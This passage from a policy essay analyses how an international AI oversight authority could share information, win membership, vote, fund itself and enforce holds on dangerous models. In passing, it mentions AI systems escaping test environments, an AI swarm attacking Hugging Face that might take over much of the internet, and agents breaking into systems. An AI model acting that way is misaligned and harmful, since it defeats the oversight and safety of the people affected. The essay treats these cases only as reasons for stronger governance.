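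The two main models compare what rivals know about each other but don't include an overseer, and this omission matters more than any of their numbers. An authority could know every developer's capabilities without revealing them to the others. The race would then continue as before, except that the authority could intervene. The danger of racing is therefore a reason to restrict what the authority shares, but only a weak reason to withhold information from it.

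### What to share with rivals

Safety methods are the best thing to share. In the two-team example, suppose a new method halves how much safety lowers a team's score, so that the score is capability minus half the safety level. To close a gap of 0.3, the team behind must now give up 0.6 of safety instead of 0.3. The leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 1, and the risk of disaster disappears. Real methods won't be that good, and some also make a model more useful to customers, which gives companies a reason not to share them. But developers are less tempted to skimp on safety when it puts them at less of a disadvantage, whoever is ahead.

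Information about incidents is also fairly safe to share, since a rival can learn how a model escaped its test environment without learning how capable the model was. The authority should remove details that reveal the model's abilities, and delay describing any flaw that others could still exploit.

| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Causes of incidents, and warnings about shared weaknesses | All developers and governments at once, with exploitable details after repairs |
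| Safety methods and most test methods | Everyone; the exact test questions stay secret |
| Whether a developer has met a rule | Member governments, and usually the public |
| Total computing power | The authority; others in broad bands or after a delay |
| Test scores of unreleased models, training methods and launch plans | The authority's testers and, where the law requires it, the home state |

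Capability leads belong in the last row, although there is an argument for revealing some of them. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for being first is high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is a suitable size. Negotiators would need a rough estimate of that gap, which the authority could give them in confidence.

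An authority that wants to keep small gaps secret has to keep large ones secret as well, even though announcing large gaps is reassuring in both race models. If it announced only the large gaps, then once developers understood the policy, they would take silence to mean that the race was close and start cutting corners, even without a leak.

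## Membership, voting and enforcement when major powers are reluctant

The states that host most of the developers might never join an authority, which could then learn little even if it guarded developers' secrets perfectly. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let an outside body demand information from its companies. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to warn each other about accidents, while Britain, Canada and the EU were looking for a wider agreement that both countries might accept.

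### What the governments want

The US government objects to international authority more than to international talks. At the UN in September, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". He also refused to slow American developers, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A few days later he hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

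The White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two announcements are otherwise nearly identical, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said they were still establishing the warning channel.

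China's government supports international rules but wants to help write them. It promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and in November it discussed AI governance with Canada. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that companies in democracies coordinate, the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". That worry is fair for any body that democracies design first and invite China to join later.

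A bilateral exchange avoids both objections because it puts no authority above the United States and China helps write the rules from the start. That may be why it moved faster than anything at the UN.

The EU wants a global pact and thinks one has become more likely. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's US midterm elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that EU officials hope a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress, but said it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

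Even after the election, Democrats need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and two thirds of senators must then approve it.

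Wiblin thinks large majorities in both parties might support smaller measures, including mandatory incident reports to Congress. Such a law would also help an international authority, because the US government would then have incident reports it could share.

### What the developers want

Amodei has set out the most detailed position of any developer. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside testing of powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists the four risks Amodei had in mind: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

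By September he wanted companies to slow down as well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
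2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the first step of the Anthropic CEO's three-step plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also supported the idea, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's suggestion could make oversight harder, since developers would keep more of their best models in-house.

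*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. They would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on models that build their successors, and independent tests that would let the government block an unsafe model. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. According to Common Dreams, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

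Part 2 also makes the third step more specific by saying that the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This fits Anthropic's paper from May, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, which argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. But keeping the controls would rule out offering China chips in return for access. Wiblin thinks stricter controls would improve the American position in any treaty talks, and they might if the United States were prepared to relax them later.

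Commercial interest plays a part in all these positions. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found that Amodei's June proposals overlapped closely with Anthropic's interests. Limits on China help an American company like Anthropic, although Amodei also wants limits on Anthropic itself.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators but writes that companies have not given them the full access they promised, because the companies still want to protect their intellectual property. If a developer is reluctant to share secrets with evaluators it invited, it will be more reluctant to share them with inspectors from a body that includes China.

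### The arguments against joining

Governments that value their sovereignty don't want foreign officials, who aren't accountable to their voters, to delay their countries' products or learn their military secrets. The terms would also be unequal for the two main home states. The United States, for example, would open several leading companies to inspection, while most members would have no such companies and could vote for inspections without facing any themselves.

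The reluctance of major powers is a strong argument against a body that could halt an American or Chinese model by majority vote, but a much weaker one against a duty to share incident reports. The United States already accepts international inspectors at chemical plants, and a country can leave a treaty it regrets joining.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the innovation argument, similar to Aidan Gomez's warning that the largest companies could use rules to shut out rivals, and also raises concerns about open-source models. A reporting duty costs too little to shut anyone out, but a 90-day wait before using a new model to build the next one could hurt developers. A developer with a six-month lead over a rival that doesn't wait would lose half of it. An authority that only gathered information would avoid most of this harm, but some of its members would want it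 to do more.

Other critics think such a body would do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If they are right, an authority that watches development and lets it continue could falsely reassure governments.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December and will host the 2027 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to sign an AI agreement there. He first offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the UN in September (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

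His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then carried out. He said the world needed standards that would secure "transparency and access", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and described four principles to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists them:

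1. People stay in control of AI systems and can notice problems and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

The second and third could give an overseer new information. Burnham hasn't specified who would receive the reports, who would choose the experts, or what would happen if a company turned them away.

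AISI sent a letter in support. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that on the current path AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to a Politico analysis relayed by Enikos, the prime minister had asked the institute to set out its most serious concerns in time for the hearing. The letter was therefore written on request for a political launch, though that doesn't make its warning wrong.

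AISI is due to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit, as a basis for discussion. Andrew Strait, who led the institute's work on societal resilience until August, expects fully formed standards to take years. British officials are thinking of two stages, with companies largely policing themselves under the first standards and a formal global agreement coming later, probably against resistance from the United States, China or both.

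The plan has few details because it is new. Burnham's team worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed a lot of work, and a Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The Miami programme has no separate session on AI. National negotiators will start shaping the Manchester agreement between December and March. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards.

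Asked in early November whether Britain could get the two main powers to agree on supervising AI, he said "that feels challenging", according to Hornung in *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*.

The G20 has advantages as a starting point because it brings together the United States, China and the largest markets, and Britain chairs it for a year. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff and can't bind its members. Russia, a member, could block a text even though Burnham has ruled out a visit by President Putin. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, isn't a member, and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, takes part mainly through the EU.

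Britain could show that it is serious by legislating first. It plans new legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A British law giving AISI the right to test models could apply to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Other governments could then see how the second and third principles work in practice.

### Three ways to start

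If governments waited until every major power agreed, the rules would cover every important developer, but a single government could hold up all the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them still haven't, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. States can still build the means of checking a ban before it takes effect. The treaty's preparatory body has built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

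A smaller coalition can begin sooner and let others join later. China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years and joined in 1992. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with 24 signatories in 1987 and now covers every UN member state, partly because its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members. But the United States, then one of the largest producers of those chemicals, pushed for the protocol from the beginning, whereas a coalition on frontier AI would have to start without the country that has most of the industry. One person familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

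An agreement between the United States and China needs only two signatures, and the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on how the two countries might use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reported to Beijing.

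Triolo also said that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to handle the notifications. The United States has no federal statute requiring such reports, so officials could have a hotline but no incident reports to share over it. InfoCom noted in September that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. Bessent's later description of "serious incidents" didn't settle either question.

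Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might have gone about as far as the relationship allows. China is close enough to the lead to think it can catch up, which makes both sides cautious. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to go further by producing joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and preparing ways to verify them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to develop the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

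A bilateral deal would leave other countries uninformed. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian hospital's computers, nothing in the announced channel would require Washington to tell Canberra. The two governments might also find it convenient to keep some accidents to themselves.

Governments can pursue more than one route at once. The United States and China could test their channel while a coalition agrees on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. If both used the same definition, the two arrangements would be fairly easy to join later. Waiting for all the major powers to agree on a full authority would waste the most time.

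### What other states can offer or deny

States without a leading developer still control several things that developers need.

| Asset | Who has it | What they could offer | What they could deny | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | The EU, India, Japan and others | One approval that counts in all of them | Sales | Their own businesses lose the models too |
| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Reliable supply | Machines, parts and servicing | Slow to take effect; US law reaches some suppliers |
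| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Priority orders | Deliveries | Both depend on American military protection |
| Data-centre sites | Norway, Malaysia, the Gulf states and others | Land and power | Permits | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Testing skill | Britain, Singapore, Japan | Flaws that others missed | Their help | Developers can do without it |

Chip-making equipment looks like the strongest source of leverage over the United States. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. But chip factories already own many of these machines and would keep running if sales stopped, so developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States can retaliate through its own export laws. Blocking sales would also harm one of the Netherlands' most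 valuable companies. The Dutch government already keeps these machines from China, with strong American encouragement, but would find it far harder to use them against the United States.

Countries have more leverage over a company when they combine their markets. The company in the earlier example, with a turnover of €40 billion, could leave a country where it earns 3% of that by giving up €1.2 billion. To leave a group of countries that accounts for 45%, it would have to give up €18 billion. A shared rule also makes it more awkward for the United States to punish one country for enforcing it.

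Skill in testing models, by contrast, is useful because it attracts cooperation and threatens nobody. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models, according to Smout and Piper. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which Canada wants to imitate. Banks in Frankfurt, Tokyo and London have much the same interest in finding out whether a new model can break into their systems.

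### Inducements, penalties and free riders

A state can benefit from the safety an authority provides without joining it. Suppose there are ten similar states. Each state that joins loses 3 points because membership exposes its companies and slows them down, but its joining also gives every state, member or not, 1 point of added safety.

- If all ten join, each gets 10 − 3 = 7.
- If nine join, the one that stays out gets 9.
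- If nobody joins, everyone gets 0.

All ten states would be better off if they all joined, but each would rather let the others join. Suppose members also get a benefit worth 2.5 that outsiders don't. A state then gains 1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.5 by joining, so it joins.

The effect of penalties, by contrast, depends on how many states impose them. If every member closes its market to outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.4 for each closed market, the seventh state gains from joining because it avoids a loss of 2.4, which is more than the net cost of 2. The sixth would only break even, so about six states need some other reason to join first. Real states are very unequal, though, and one large market may count for more than six small ones.

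| Measure | How it would work | Free-rider problem |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Members' hospitals and banks get new models early to repair their systems | Outsiders wait for the public release or a free download |
| Shared benefits | Members get cheap computing or medical tools | States join for the benefits and do little checking |
| Recognition of tests | A test in one member country counts in all of them | Countries rely on each other's testers, and companies choose the most lenient |
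| Loss of market | Members bar models from developers that refuse disclosure | Each member would rather the others did it |
| Loss of chip supply | Suppliers stop selling to outsiders | Other suppliers take the orders, and smugglers the rest |
| Loss of certification | The authority withdraws its approval of a state's regulation | Members go easy on states they depend on |

Mutual recognition of tests is the best incentive for governments to join at the start. A developer facing eight national evaluations could replace them with one, so companies would lobby their governments to join. To stop developers from choosing an easy test, the authority could assign the tester.

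Most of these inducements would do little for the United States, which already has the models and the chips. It would gain more from early warning of attacks, reports of flaws that foreign testers find, and above all access to Chinese laboratories, which only China can offer. Smaller states might therefore do more good by making an exchange between the two countries possible, for example by supplying neutral inspectors, than by threatening either.

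### Seats, votes and money

The IAEA reserves seats on its 35-state board for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, whatever the other members think of them, and fills the rest by election, mostly by region. An AI authority could similarly guarantee seats to the United States and China, and would not have to give them a veto.

The voting rule determines whether the authority can inspect a country that objects. The weighted rule in this table weights votes by each country's share of computing power in the largest known clusters, which is 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

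| Rule for ordering an inspection | Can the US alone protect an American developer? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | So can every other member |
| Majority, one vote per state | No | The US probably stays out |
| Majority, votes weighted by computing power | Yes | The US could also order inspections in China on its own |
| Majority of all members and of the two home states | Yes | China has the same protection |
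| The same, with Britain as a third home state | No | Any two of the three can block |
| Goes ahead unless three quarters object | No | Few inspections could be stopped |

The fourth and fifth rows depend on the fact that a majority of two is two. A separate vote for the home states therefore gives each of them a veto until a third state qualifies. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar double majority. Two thirds of its members can tighten the limits on a chemical for everyone if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.

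An authority could use different rules for different decisions. Its staff could choose routine visits at random, without a vote. A majority could order a special inspection, and a decision to stop a model could require the consent of the developer's home state. Home states would give up some control over information about their companies but keep control over what those companies may build.

A member that pays a large share of the budget has influence beyond its vote. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the first head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and suggested it might withhold its dues, which covered more than a fifth of the budget. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but didn't reinstate him. By the time the United States left the World Health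 Organization in January 2026, the organisation had cut its planned budget by about a fifth.

An AI authority funded by a levy on developers would not depend on one government for money. The European Central Bank charges the banks it supervises. An authority with 400 staff, at an average cost of €250,000 each, would need €100 million a year. If eight developers split this equally, each would pay €12.5 million, or about 0.03% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

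The levy has to be compulsory, and the company paying it must not choose who spends it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator paid that much by a single developer has a strong reason to keep that developer's business. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, because its funders have personal ties to Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

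Staff need protection too. A single long term for the director-general, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make another Bustani case less likely. Members should also be unable to recall inspectors, which they can easily do when the inspectors are national officials on loan.

### When a model crosses a threshold

Several proposals would have governments act when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but few say what happens the next morning. An agreement could set out the steps in advance:

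1. Within 24 hours of the test result, the developer tells its home state and the authority.
2. The developer puts the model on hold. Staff can keep studying it, but can't release it, give it more access or use it to train a successor.
3. Within 10 days, the authority's testers repeat the test.
4. By day 30, the board decides about the hold.

The outcome may depend on what happens if the board can't decide. On a board of 15 where any decision takes eight votes, seven members might vote to keep the hold and six to end it, while two abstain. With the same votes, the developer can go ahead if the hold ends unless the board extends it, but must wait if the hold lasts until the board lifts it.

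Home states would accept the first version far more readily, and it would still give the authority 30 days to run its own test and warn others. The second version is safer, but a few states could use it to delay a rival's model indefinitely.

In either case, the home state must require its developers by law to follow the steps. If a company ignored the hold, the authority could only report the violation.

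### How the Security Council veto protects the home states

The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, and an AI authority under the UN would probably do the same. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

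If an American developer refused to admit inspectors and the US government supported it, the United States could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council even if the other fourteen members voted for them. A country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it can vote on sanctions against itself. The United States could also block a UN Charter amendment to remove the veto, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment.

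The veto would protect almost the whole industry, including the American and Chinese developers, Google DeepMind in Britain and Mistral in France. Of the companies mentioned in these debates, only Cohere is based in a country without a veto, Canada, which is one of the keenest supporters of oversight.

A permanent member of the Security Council can also shield an ally. In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Council over its destroyed reactor, with Russia and China voting against, and the Council took no action. In 2017, after UN investigators blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate and the investigation closed.

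The following year, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got round this by voting 82 to 24 to give the convention's own inspectorate the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia voted against but had no veto there. The inspectorate later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote.

An AI authority should therefore have the power to investigate, reach a finding and publish it without the Security Council's approval. Members could write penalties into their own laws, so that their markets would close automatically to a developer once the authority published a finding against it. The United States or China could still retaliate, and both have more means of doing so than Syria had. But neither could stop the other members from learning that a developer had refused to admit inspectors.
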